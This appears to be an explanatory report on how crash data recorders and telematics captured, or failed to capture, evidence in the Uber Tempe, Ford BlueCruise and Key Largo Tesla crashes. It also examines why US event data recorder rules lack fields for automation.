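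Because Uber had kept the sensor data from the crash, it could use them to test its software changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the company ran the data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

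The simulation is good evidence that the repairs addressed this case, but Uber ran it itself, on a crash its engineers knew in detail. One replay can't show how the software would handle other pedestrians, or how often it would now brake unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber had also planned some of its technical changes before the crash, so the investigation did not prompt all of them.

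### Why this record existed

Uber kept such a detailed log because it was still developing the car. Its Tempe operation existed to test the ADS and collect data for improving it, and engineers regularly reviewed recorded video. A fault in data recording could make the ADS sound an alert and hand control back to the operator, so the car was not meant to keep driving itself without a record. This rule is sensible for a test vehicle, though a sudden handover is also risky.

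No standard determined what the log contained. Arizona's rules for test vehicles did not mention recording. Voluntary federal guidance "encouraged" companies to collect data that investigators could use to establish the cause of a crash. Uber defined its own classes, goals and tracking rules, which were easy to misread without shared definitions. The *Vehicle Automation Report* calls the same class "other" in some places and "unknown" in others. Its text says that the software first classified the woman as "other", but its table begins with the radar's classification of "vehicle".

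Investigators depended on Uber to read the data. The company gave them a summary of the main events, including the classifications and predicted paths, and at their request a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build the timeline. An Uber manager and a Volvo manager were members of the NTSB group that examined the automation. Investigators could check the vehicle's motion independently using Volvo's modules, but not the classifications or predictions. The NTSB describes Uber's dataset as comprehensive, but no rule required Uber to store the classifications. If it hadn't, investigators would have had no other source for them.

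A production car's recorder has a different purpose than Uber's logs and usually keeps much less, as investigators later found with two Ford crashes. The Volvo modules in the Tempe car covered 8 to 15 seconds, about long enough for the whole sequence from detection to impact, but they stored no object classes or predicted paths. One module could record when Volvo's driver-assistance functions activated, but it was empty because Uber had switched those functions off.

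Limited storage is a weak reason for leaving out the internal state. At 20 bytes per entry, the eleven rows of the timeline would fill 220 bytes. No one can know in advance which object will matter, so the log has to cover them all, but similar entries for a hundred objects would still take only about 22 kilobytes. Storage is a stronger reason for limiting how much raw sensor data a maker keeps.

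In July 2018 Pennsylvania began asking companies that applied for its testing permit to confirm that their vehicles could record operational data before a collision, but it did not specify which data. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) mentioned the need for more robust event data recorders in automated vehicles, a need that an earlier Tesla crash had already exposed. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require test companies to submit safety self-assessments, and that it evaluate them. Data recording is one of the twelve topics in NHTSA's guidance for the assessments. In comments to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) called for standardised data collection from automated vehicles and still classed the agency's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

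## What the recorders missed in two Ford BlueCruise crashes

Two Ford Mustang Mach-E crashes in 2024 show how the sparser records of production cars can hinder an investigation. The cars had the same automation software and crashed in much the same way, just over a week apart, but their recorders captured quite different data.

Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane. On certain mapped highways the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it since 2021.

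The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the same lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the state's legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, had minor injuries.

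On 3 March, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. Both of those drivers died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries, and she too had been drinking.

Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved in either crash. NHTSA reached the same conclusion from its own analysis of the two event data recorders. Explaining why the drivers and the cars didn't react was harder.

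### Five records of each crash

Each Ford had three modules that stored data in the car. Each car was also in two Ford telematics programs, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Record | Trigger | Rate and period | Who could read it | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (contains the EDR) | A sudden change in acceleration | 5 or 10 samples a second, from 5 s before impact | Police | 74.7 mph at impact; no braking or swerving; emergency braking enabled but not requested | 72.4 mph at impact; otherwise the same |
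| Driver-monitoring module | Airbag module activation, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, but only with BlueCruise on | 5 samples a second, from 5 s before to 1 s after; one photo, 2 s before | Ford, with a supplier's tool | Gaze moving between the road and the centre screen | Gaze on the windscreen throughout; photo of the driver holding a dark object |
| BlueCruise module | Events such as airbag module activation or automatic emergency braking | 5 samples a second, from 2 s before to 3.8 s after; six images of the road, one a second | Ford | Nothing about the crash | Vehicles detected, system status and images; last 2.8 s of data invalid |
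| Telematic One | Driving on a highway mapped for BlueCruise | 1 sample a second, continuously | Ford | About 10 minutes, ending 5 min 30 s before impact | Nothing from this trip |
| Telematic Two | A change in driver-monitoring status, such as an alert | One entry per change | Ford | From 25 min to 6 s before impact; alerts at 29 s and 8 s | From 16 min to 23 s before impact; alert at 26 s |

Part 563 covers only the EDR in the airbag module, which was the only record the police could read without Ford's help. The EDR has no field for BlueCruise. A month after the second crash, a Pennsylvania officer asked the NTSB whether it had experience with the system. The NTSB believes that neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

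In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module recorded the mode as "hands-free". In San Antonio, that module held no data, but other evidence suggested that BlueCruise was on. The driver told police it was, and Telematic Two recorded the car's mode changes until six seconds before impact. The driver-monitoring module had also saved data, which it does only while BlueCruise is on.

Telematic One should have been the most useful of the five for the minutes before a crash, because it logs speed, location, BlueCruise status and warnings over time without needing a crash trigger. But it sends its data periodically, when the wireless signal allows, and the data it sent covered neither crash. The NTSB does not explain the gaps. In San Antonio, the last batch of data may never have left the car, but that would not obviously explain why an entire trip was missing in Philadelphia.

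Telematic Two, a set of event records, contained far less data but contributed more. Investigators were partly lucky to have it, because Ford collects this data only from a limited number of randomly selected cars. If the San Antonio car had not been among them, investigators would have had no data on the driver's attention before the last five seconds.

### Where the San Antonio driver was looking

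A BlueCruise camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. When the driver has looked away for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning and usually sounds a chime with it. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel at that moment, the chime comes three seconds later. An alert with a chime therefore means the driver had been looking away for either five or eight seconds, and Telematic Two doesn't record which.

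Combining these alerts with the driver-monitoring module gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze or alert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or 37 to 29 | Away from the road | Inferred from the alert at 29 s |
| 29 | Warning and chime | Telematic Two |
| 13 or 16 to 8 | Away from the road | Inferred from the alert at 8 s |
| 8 | Warning and chime | Telematic Two |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | Driver-monitoring module |
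| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Driver-monitoring module |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | Driver-monitoring module |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Driver-monitoring module |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | Driver-monitoring module |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Driver-monitoring module |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second and at the screen for four. One passage of the NTSB report gives his time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single glance, and the glances listed elsewhere in the report add up to one second. The module sampled every 0.2 seconds, so each glance could have been up to 0.2 seconds shorter or longer than recorded. None was long enough for him to see that the Honda was stationary and react.

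The car gave no alert in those five seconds because each glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds, restarted the five-second timer. The module also recorded that the system had classified the driver as "attentive", with medium to high confidence. Investigators could see that this was wrong because the module also stored the direction of his gaze. If Ford had saved only the classification, the record would have shown an attentive driver running into a stationary car. Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, asks for a system that adds up repeated short glances and resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. None of his last three glances was that long.

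For the last 30 seconds, the NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds. It adds the four seconds from the driver-monitoring module to the time behind the two alerts:

4 + 5 + 5 = 14 s, or 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 s.

This sum counts some time outside the 30 seconds. The look that set off the first alert began 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so only its final second belongs in the total. Counting only what falls inside the window gives

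4 + 1 + 5 = 10 s, or 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 s.

These are minimums, because he may have kept looking away for a moment after each chime. He must have looked up eventually, or the warnings would have escalated, but no record shows how long he then watched the road. The estimate of 14 to 20 seconds fits better if it covers the last 34 to 37 seconds. Either way, he was looking away for much of the half-minute before the crash, so the finding that he was distracted still holds.

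The driver told Ford that he might have glanced at the navigation directions on the centre screen, which fits the recorded gaze. He also said that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts, which the records contradict. Investigators could not check what the screen was displaying because no commercially available tool could read the module that controls it. They also never obtained the records of a second phone he had with him. The NTSB therefore says only that the navigation system likely caused the distraction.

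### A wrong reading in Philadelphia

The second driver received one alert, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, her driver-monitoring module recorded a steady gaze at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. From these data alone, an investigator might have concluded that she watched the road and still drove into a stopped car, and might have tried to explain the crash by the darkness, the alcohol or the bend in the road.

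The only photo the module saved, taken two seconds before impact, suggested otherwise. It showed her with her eyes open, her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around what looked like a phone, a dark, rectangular object at the edge of the frame.

In November 2024 investigators tested whether the camera system could classify a look at a phone as a look at the road. They put a volunteer of similar height in a stationary Mach-E and matched his position to the photo. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the system reported "front windshield" every time. When he looked at the same part of the wheel without a phone, it reported "instruments". The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

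The test shows only that the driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert. Her phone company's records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not check for activity in other apps because they did not get access to the phone. The NTSB concluded that phone use was likely, but it would have had very little evidence for this without the photo.

### Braking enabled and braking requested

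The airbag modules stored two separate data elements for automatic emergency braking: whether the function was enabled, and whether the car's software had requested it. Drivers of the Mach-E can switch the function off after starting the car, and BlueCruise works without it. A single field that read "emergency braking: inactive" would fit several different failures:

| Enabled | Requested | Car braked | Where to look for the fault |
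|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The driver's decision to switch it off, and the design that allowed this |
| Yes | No | No | Detection of the hazard, or the confidence needed to brake |
| Yes | Yes | No | The brakes, or the connection to them |

In both crashes the function was enabled and the software sent no braking command. Investigators could therefore rule out that the driver had switched the function off or that the brakes had failed to respond to a command.

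The two fields don't distinguish a car that never detected the obstacle from one that detected it with too little confidence to brake. For the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module's data showed which had happened. The combined radar and camera data contained no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Elantra was about 15 metres away. The system then gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The camera alone had not registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar. Radar often picks up bridges and signs, so makers are reluctant to let it trigger hard braking without support from the camera.

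A separate function, forward collision warning, needs less certainty because a false alarm does less harm. The software requested this warning during the last 0.2 seconds, far too late to help. The module does not record whether the car issued the warning, so nobody knows whether the driver saw or heard anything.

Investigators could explain part of both failures without a log. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule to avoid sudden braking for objects such as signs and overpasses. Both cars were travelling above 65 mph, so the cruise control behaved as designed.

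### What stayed unknown

Several questions that bear on the causes, or on what Ford should repair, remained open:

| Question | Why the records do not answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the radar or camera detect the Honda, and with what confidence? | The BlueCruise module saved nothing in San Antonio |
| Did the San Antonio car request a collision warning? | Only the BlueCruise module records these warnings |
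| Had a car ahead of the Ford just swerved away in Philadelphia? | The BlueCruise module kept only 2 s before impact |
| Were the Elantra's rear lights on? | The images of the road measured only 160 by 120 pixels |
| Was the cruise control adjusting to the speed limit? | No recorder or telematics program stores this |

In its statement of probable cause for the San Antonio crash, the NTSB cites the system's inability to "detect and respond to" the Honda. The records show that the car did not respond, but because detection data are missing, they don't show whether it detected the Honda. A low-confidence radar detection would also have produced no braking request. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car at night and at such speeds, which makes a low-confidence detection as plausible as no detection. A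 low-confidence detection would point engineers to the way the software combines its sensors, while no detection would point them to the sensors themselves.

The lost images might also have shown whether the Honda had its lights on. A witness who had changed lanes to avoid it did not recall any lights. Investigators found a stretched filament in one of its tail-light bulbs, a sign that the filament was hot at impact. So either the brake light or the parking light was on, but they couldn't tell which.

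### Testing Ford's explanation for the empty module

Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio crash might have suddenly lost the power it needed to store its data. But the NTSB points out that police photographs and body camera footage show the car's hazard lights flashing. The first officers arrived about seven minutes after the crash, so the car still had power long after the module should have finished saving.

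The driver-monitoring module saved its full record, including the second after impact, so it had power when the BlueCruise module should have been recording. The force of the crash doesn't explain the difference between the two cars either. The Philadelphia car lost more speed, 39.8 mph compared with 34.2 mph, and its BlueCruise module saved a record.

Together, these facts rule out a lasting loss of power throughout the car. But a brief interruption or a damaged connection could have affected only the BlueCruise module, since hazard lights can flash while one module has no power. Even in Philadelphia, most of that module's data from after the impact were invalid, so it may be vulnerable in a crash. It is also possible that the trigger never reached the module, or that the module's software failed while writing. The NTSB could not determine the reason.

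Investigators might have learned why the BlueCruise module's record was missing if the module had logged its supply voltage and written one entry when it received the trigger and another when it finished the save. Those entries could have shown how far it got. In Philadelphia, the Prius's recorder also had no entry for the crash, but it works only with the ignition on, so investigators could conclude that the car was probably switched off. They couldn't draw a similar conclusion from the BlueCruise module's missing record because nobody knew why it was missing.

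### Two seconds of data in Philadelphia

Shortly before the Philadelphia crash, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers further on. If the Genesis had been directly in front of the Ford, it could have hidden the Elantra until the last moment, a scenario safety testers call a "cut-out".

The BlueCruise module probably recorded the end of the manoeuvre. Two seconds before impact, it recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and 4.65 metres to the right, while the Elantra was about 64 metres ahead. The recorded time to collision with the moving vehicle was 7.3 seconds, so the Ford was closing on it at 71 / 7.3 = 9.7 m/s, or about 22 mph. That puts the other vehicle's speed at roughly 49 mph. In the next sample, 0.2 seconds later, the other vehicle was another 0.4 metres to the right, and it does not appear in the record after that.

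The NTSB concluded that this was most likely the Genesis leaving the Ford's path, based on its position and the tyre marks on the road. But two samples can't show when the Genesis began to change lanes. The module also stores data only on the vehicle it identifies as directly ahead, although the system tracks several at once, so it stopped recording the Genesis once that car was no longer classified as the lead vehicle.

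The timing matters for judging both the driver and the car. On an empty road, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, about five seconds at 71 mph. If the Genesis blocked the view for the first three of those seconds, even a sober and attentive driver might have been unable to stop. The NTSB still found that the driver had adequate opportunity to react, but it based this on an attentive driver keeping to the 45 mph limit, and how much time a driver had at 72 mph remains unknown.

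A longer record would have needed very little storage. At five samples a second, 30 seconds of data fill 150 rows instead of 10. Images take more space, but Ford's allocation of that space looks odd. The photo of the driver has about 64 times as many pixels as each image of the road. The road images were too coarse to show whether the Elantra's rear lights were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights.

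The question about the speed limit arose because Ford had left out a data element. The Mach-E has an optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that adjusts the set speed to the posted limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph. In a 45 mph zone, it would have allowed at most 65 mph. The car was traveling at over 70 mph, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off.

That inference assumes that the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and if the function had used that limit, its 20 mph margin would have allowed 75 mph. Speeds from Telematic Two lend the NTSB some support, since the car was doing 78 mph under automation 86 seconds before the crash. The function would not have allowed that speed even with a 55 mph limit, unless the driver was pressing the accelerator. If the car had recorded the function's status and the speed limit it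 had detected, investigators would not have needed to infer them. Those records would also have shown whether Ford needed to make drivers use the function or to make it read signs better.

### Ford's response

Before the NTSB hearing in March 2026, Ford described BlueCruise as a "convenience feature" that followed industry standards for partial automation, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). After the hearing, a spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (2026).

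The NTSB's findings support Ford on the driving itself. The agency blamed both crashes primarily on the drivers and considered the situations likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. But in the San Antonio crash, the module that would have shown a sensor or software failure saved no data, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence that none occurred. The module's failure to record is also hard to describe as anything but an equipment fault.

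Ford deserves credit for recording the gaze data, the photos and the detections, which no federal rule required. Its staff also retrieved and decrypted them for the investigators. The NTSB wants such recording to be required, and it asked Ford to make BlueCruise warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road. Ford told CNN that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration".

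## Why US recorder rules have no data elements for automation

In both Ford crashes, police could read the event data recorders (EDRs) without the manufacturer's help, but the recorders had no field for BlueCruise. Part 563, the federal rule on what EDRs record, doesn't require one. The NTSB has wanted data elements for automation since 2017. NHTSA, which writes the rule, has since decided that EDRs must record for longer and more often, but it has not added any data elements.

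### What Part 563 requires

No US rule requires carmakers to install event data recorders (EDRs). NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) explains that Part 563 applies only to light vehicles whose makers have chosen to install one. NHTSA proposed making EDRs mandatory in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. It estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have an EDR that complies with Part 563.

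A maker that fits an EDR must record 15 data elements. Most elements on a second list are optional, but a maker that records one must do so in the prescribed way. The rule sets the range, accuracy and resolution of every element on both lists. The data must survive standard front and side crash tests, and the maker must ensure that a tool for reading them is on sale within 90 days of the model's first sale.

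Seven of the elements cover the seconds before a crash:

| Data element | Required? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | Yes | Whether the driver or cruise control was holding it |
| Engine throttle or accelerator pedal | Yes | For the throttle, whether a foot or software opened it |
| Service brake, on or off | Yes | Whether the car's software requested braking |
| Steering input | Optional | Whether the driver or software turned the wheel |
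| Engine speed | Optional | Who or what was controlling it |
| Anti-lock brakes, engaged or not | Optional | Whether any other automatic function was on |
| Stability control: on, off or engaged | Optional | Whether any other automatic function was on |

Most of the other elements describe the crash, including seat-belt use and airbag timing. None records whether adaptive cruise control, lane centring or a partial automation system was on. An element for partial automation could take much the same form as the existing one for stability control, which records whether an automatic function was available and whether it was acting.

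### Williston and the recommendations of 2017

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla using partial automation hit a tractor-semitrailer near Williston, Florida. It was the first fatal crash of this kind that the NTSB investigated, and investigators depended on Tesla to read the car's data. In September 2017 the NTSB made three recommendations about recording:

- H-17-37 asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash, including whether the system was in control and how often and for how long it acted.
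- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use those definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available at least to itself and the NTSB.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and to require makers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with automation on.

The benchmark in H-17-39 depended on the definitions in H-17-37, which the department delegated to NHTSA, so NHTSA ended up with both tasks. In 2020 the NTSB classified the response to all three recommendations as unacceptable.

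That June, NHTSA reported that it was working with SAE International on a data logger for automated driving systems and with the UN on requirements for recorders. In a comment to NHTSA, the NTSB (2022) recalls replying that this work was crucial for highly automated vehicles, but that the recommendations were about Level 2. The NTSB had also asked for data on the status of adaptive cruise control, lane centring, automatic emergency braking and driver monitoring. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 then met part of H-17-40 by requiring companies to report certain crashes, but it did not require their cars to record anything.

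### Longer records of the same things

NHTSA was already changing Part 563 for a different reason. In 2015 Congress had told it to study how long EDRs should record before a crash, and to issue a rule within two years of reporting the results. NHTSA reported in September 2018, so the rule was due in September 2020, but NHTSA issued it in December 2024.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2022), the proposal for that rule, describes the study. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined EDR data from 1,583 rear-end, junction and road-departure crashes. In each group, the existing five-second record missed the start of braking in 35% of cases and the start of evasive steering in 64% to 88%, depending on the type of crash. To find a better length, the researchers used studies that had filmed and measured ordinary driving. They concluded that 20 seconds would cover what drivers did before at least 90%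 of crashes. Much of that time is needed only for junctions, which take a long time to approach and cross. For the other two types of crash, 12.3 seconds would be enough.

NHTSA therefore proposed that EDRs record 20 seconds of pre-crash data instead of five, at ten samples a second instead of two. At two samples a second, an EDR can fail to record that a driver pressed and released the brake within half a second. The proposal raises the number of samples for each of the seven pre-crash elements from 11 to 201.

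NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote to the proposal that Part 563 has no required or optional elements specific to crash-avoidance technology. It argued that the status of the brake, accelerator and steering would still help people understand how such technology performed. The NTSB disagreed, saying that these elements were not enough to fully understand the use of Level 2 systems. The Philadelphia crash supports the NTSB's view. A record of 72 mph with no braking or swerving is as consistent with a distracted driver in a car without automation as with one using BlueCruise, and 20 seconds of the same data would not show which it was.

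Safety groups, insurers and others who commented on the proposal also asked for driver-assistance elements. NHTSA agreed that these might help with reconstruction, but ruled them outside the scope of the December 2024 amendment and left them for possible later rules. Its autumn 2024 agenda included a first step towards adding elements for partial automation, but according to the NTSB, NHTSA terminated that plan in 2025.

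The 2024 amendment set a compliance date of 1 September 2027 for the longer recording, and two industry bodies and the carmaker FCA petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule issued on 18 May, replaced that date with a four-year phase-in from 1 September 2028. The phase-in starts with a quarter of each maker's vehicles and runs to 2031, with extra time for small makers, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* (2026). Even then, 15 years after the Williston crash, a compliant EDR won't have to show whether automation was on.

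### The recommendation of 2026

After investigating the Ford crashes, the NTSB closed the three recommendations of 2017 as "unacceptable action/superseded" and tried a more direct approach. Its letter to NHTSA of 14 April, NTSB (2026), asks the agency to amend Part 563 itself. Under the new recommendation, H-26-3, every new car capable of Level 2 would have to record, at a minimum:

- whether a system was available;
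- whether it was engaged, and whether it refused to activate;
- alerts to the driver;
- system faults.

The recommendation lists automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning, driver monitoring, lane departure prevention, lane centring and the partial automation system itself. The letter requested a reply within 90 days, by mid-July. The 18 May rule, issued five weeks after the letter, dealt with the compliance schedule.

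If Part 563 included data elements for automation, its requirement that manufacturers make a reading tool available would cover them. A police officer could then find out, without asking Ford, whether BlueCruise was on.

The list is less useful for explaining why a system failed, because it has no element for what the system detected or commanded. The NTSB's own report on the Ford crashes mentions hazard detection among the information that investigators can't count on having. If the San Antonio car had recorded the minimum list for 20 seconds, its EDR would have shown that BlueCruise was engaged and that the driver received an alert 8 seconds before impact. It would not have shown the alert 29 seconds before impact or whether the car had detected the stationary Honda. The 2017 recommendation was more demanding in one respect, since it included the frequency and duration of control actions.

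### What makers record anyway

Firey's benchmarking study for NHTSA shows what automakers record without a rule requiring it. The study covered 18 models from model years 2022 to 2024. The most common addition to the Part 563 elements was another airbag element, knee airbag deployment.

| Data element outside Part 563 | Makers recording it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Knee airbag deployment | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control status | 8 |
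| Automatic emergency braking status | 7 |
| Conventional cruise control status | 7 |
| Forward collision warning status | 5 |
| Status of automatically commanded steering | 0 |
| Braking request, by driver or vehicle | 0 |

The two gaps matter most for Level 2 crashes. A record that adaptive cruise control was on doesn't show whether the car was also steering. Without the source of a braking request, investigators may be unable to tell whether an attentive driver braked or the car braked for an inattentive one. Some makers may record this information in their own fields, as Ford does for emergency braking requests in the Mach-E's airbag module, but then investigators need to know what each maker's fields mean.

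The sample is small, with one model for most makers. The steering element comes from a UN list formalised in 2023, after many of these cars had been designed. Still, common definitions exist. Together, the UN and SAE International have identified 62 elements that Part 563 lacks, and ten of these appear in similar form on both lists.

### Why the gap has lasted

NHTSA has explained some of its decisions, and industry bodies have explained their objections to longer recording. Other plausible reasons for the gap don't appear in the rulemaking documents at all:

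| Possible reason | Documented or inferred? | The NTSB's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Part 563 dates from the airbag era | Origins documented, their effect today inferred | The list has not changed since 2006, despite new technology |
| Congress asked only about recording time | Documented, as NHTSA's reason in 2024 | It appreciates the constraint but finds the result too narrow |
| Driver inputs are informative enough | Documented, as NHTSA's argument in 2022 | They can't give comprehensive insight into Level 2 use |
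| Cost and memory | Documented for longer recording, inferred for automation | NHTSA should make a concerted effort to solve the capacity problem |
| Systems differ between makers | Inferred | No direct reply, but in 2017 it asked for common definitions |
| It is too early to fix the elements | Partly documented | The European Union already requires comparable data |
| Privacy | Documented for longer recording, inferred for automation | None |
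| Liability | Inferred | None |
| Agency priorities | Decisions documented, motives inferred | The inaction is "alarming" |

The rule's text shows that it was written with airbags in mind. It covers only vehicles that must have frontal airbags, and its statement of purpose, reprinted on the regulations site CustomsMobile, gives "advanced restraint systems" as its example of safety equipment. The EDR is often inside the airbag module. This focus on airbags explains the 2006 list of data elements well, but not why NHTSA kept the list in 2024.

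NHTSA's stated reason for leaving out automation elements, the scope of the rulemaking, is only a partial explanation. Congress told the agency to settle the recording time, but the 2022 proposal also raised the sampling rate, so NHTSA was willing to go beyond that instruction when it saw a need. Its autumn 2024 plan suggests that it saw a way to add automation elements through a separate rule. The reason it dropped that plan is undocumented.

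The study that Congress ordered could not have supported adding automation elements either. Critics pointed out that its crash data came from cars without modern safety features. NHTSA answered that the available EDR data generally had no details of such features, since Part 563 does not require them. The lack of these elements was therefore one reason the evidence for changing the rule did not cover automation.

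NHTSA also seems to have thought it too early to choose elements. It said it might consider harmonised elements after reviewing international work that was still under way. In December 2024 it wrote that it did not know whether active safety features would be universally adopted. That doubt is strange in the case of emergency braking, because seven months earlier NHTSA had issued a rule requiring it on all new light vehicles, most of them by September 2029.

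#### Cost and memory

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents makers, put the cost of the longer recording at $5.40 per vehicle plus $8.4 million per maker for development and testing. With 17 makers and 16.4 million vehicles a year, that comes to

17 × $8.4 million + 16.4 million × $5.40 ≈ $231 million

in the first year and about $89 million in each later year. NHTSA's own estimate was $13 million to $34 million a year. Part of the difference comes from how much each side assumed makers would record. General Motors said its memory per event would have to grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, but it was counting 46 pre-crash elements at the higher rate, and the rule requires that rate for seven at most.

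Would automation elements need much memory? The NTSB's minimum list amounts to roughly five yes-or-no values (available, engaged, activation refused, alert given, fault) for each of six systems. Those 30 values fit into four bytes, so 20 seconds at ten samples a second would take

4 × 201 = 804 bytes.

That is less than the 1,330 bytes per event that NHTSA estimated for the longer recording of all seven existing elements.

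The need for testing is a better argument against adding automation elements than the need for memory. The EDR shares its processor and reserve power with the airbags, so makers have to show that extra recording can't interfere with an airbag. But they must now do this work for the longer recording anyway. Adding automation elements in the same redesign would probably have cost less than redesigning the recorder again later.

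At least one supplier, Bosch, favored new elements. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), Bosch argued in its comments on the 2022 proposal that capturing data on new vehicle technologies was more beneficial than recording for longer. Bosch also suggested separate recorders for automated driving, which would avoid crowding the airbag module.

The amendment could reduce the automation data that EDRs already record. The automakers' alliance warned that some companies might stop recording the status of driver-assistance systems to free up resources. NHTSA accepted that makers might have to reallocate memory from voluntary elements, reasoning that Congress had given priority to recording time. An EDR might then store 20 seconds of brake and accelerator data but lose the field that showed whether adaptive cruise control was on.

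#### A rule that makers can avoid

Because EDRs are voluntary, a maker that dislikes the requirements can leave the recorder out. Several commenters raised this risk in 2022, but NHTSA wrote in its 2024 final rule that it did not share the concern. By November 2025 it had changed its position and proposed the delay, partly because makers might otherwise stop fitting recorders in some models. FCA, one of the petitioners, said that removing EDRs would not fit its own safety and transparency goals, so makers may be less likely to remove them than this concern suggests.

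Even so, the option of leaving out EDRs gives makers some bargaining power, and it would apply just as much to a rule on automation elements. NHTSA's documents don't show that this worry led it to drop the plan of autumn 2024, but both decisions fell in the same year. Making EDRs compulsory would remove the problem. NHTSA withdrew that idea in 2019 because almost all cars had an EDR, but this also meant it could not stop makers from removing them when the requirements grew.

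#### Privacy, differing designs and liability

SAE International's EDR committee objected that 20 seconds of data would capture driver behaviour unrelated to the crash. It said that NHTSA had cut its original proposal of eight seconds to five in 2006 partly to protect drivers' privacy. In 2022, NHTSA said it had chosen five seconds because of the risk of overloading the EDR's processor. On privacy, it replied that EDRs record nothing that identifies a person, that they regularly overwrite their data unless a crash triggers a save, and that the data belong to the car's owner or lessee under federal law. Whether cruise control was on seems no more private than whether the driver braked. A record of where the driver was looking is more sensitive, but the NTSB's minimum list includes only the driver-monitoring system's status, alerts and faults.

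Differences between systems make some elements harder to standardize than others. SAE's recommended practice for EDRs allows makers to change an element's format, range, units and sampling rate to suit their hardware. Every Level 2 system can be on or off, so a common definition of "engaged" should be possible. Internal state is harder to standardize because Ford, for example, rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, while another maker may use a different scale or combine its sensors in a way that produces no comparable number. This difficulty is a reason to start by requiring status and alerts, rather than to require nothing.

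None of the industry objections that NHTSA summarises in its rulemaking documents mentions liability. Makers might well worry about it, since an EDR that showed automation engaged and no braking request would help someone suing them. Recorder data could also help a maker by showing that the car had warned the driver, or that automation was off. How much a maker gains or loses depends on the crash and on whether the maker alone can read the data.

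## Who controlled the crash data in the Key Largo Tesla case

For years after a fatal 2019 crash in the Florida Keys, only Tesla could search for the most detailed record of it. The car had saved that record, and a copy reached Tesla's servers within minutes. The victims' lawyers got the record more than five years later, after an outside expert recovered the car's copy.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her estate sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo did in 2022, both arguing that Autopilot was defective.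 A federal court joined the cases as *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### Two copies of one file

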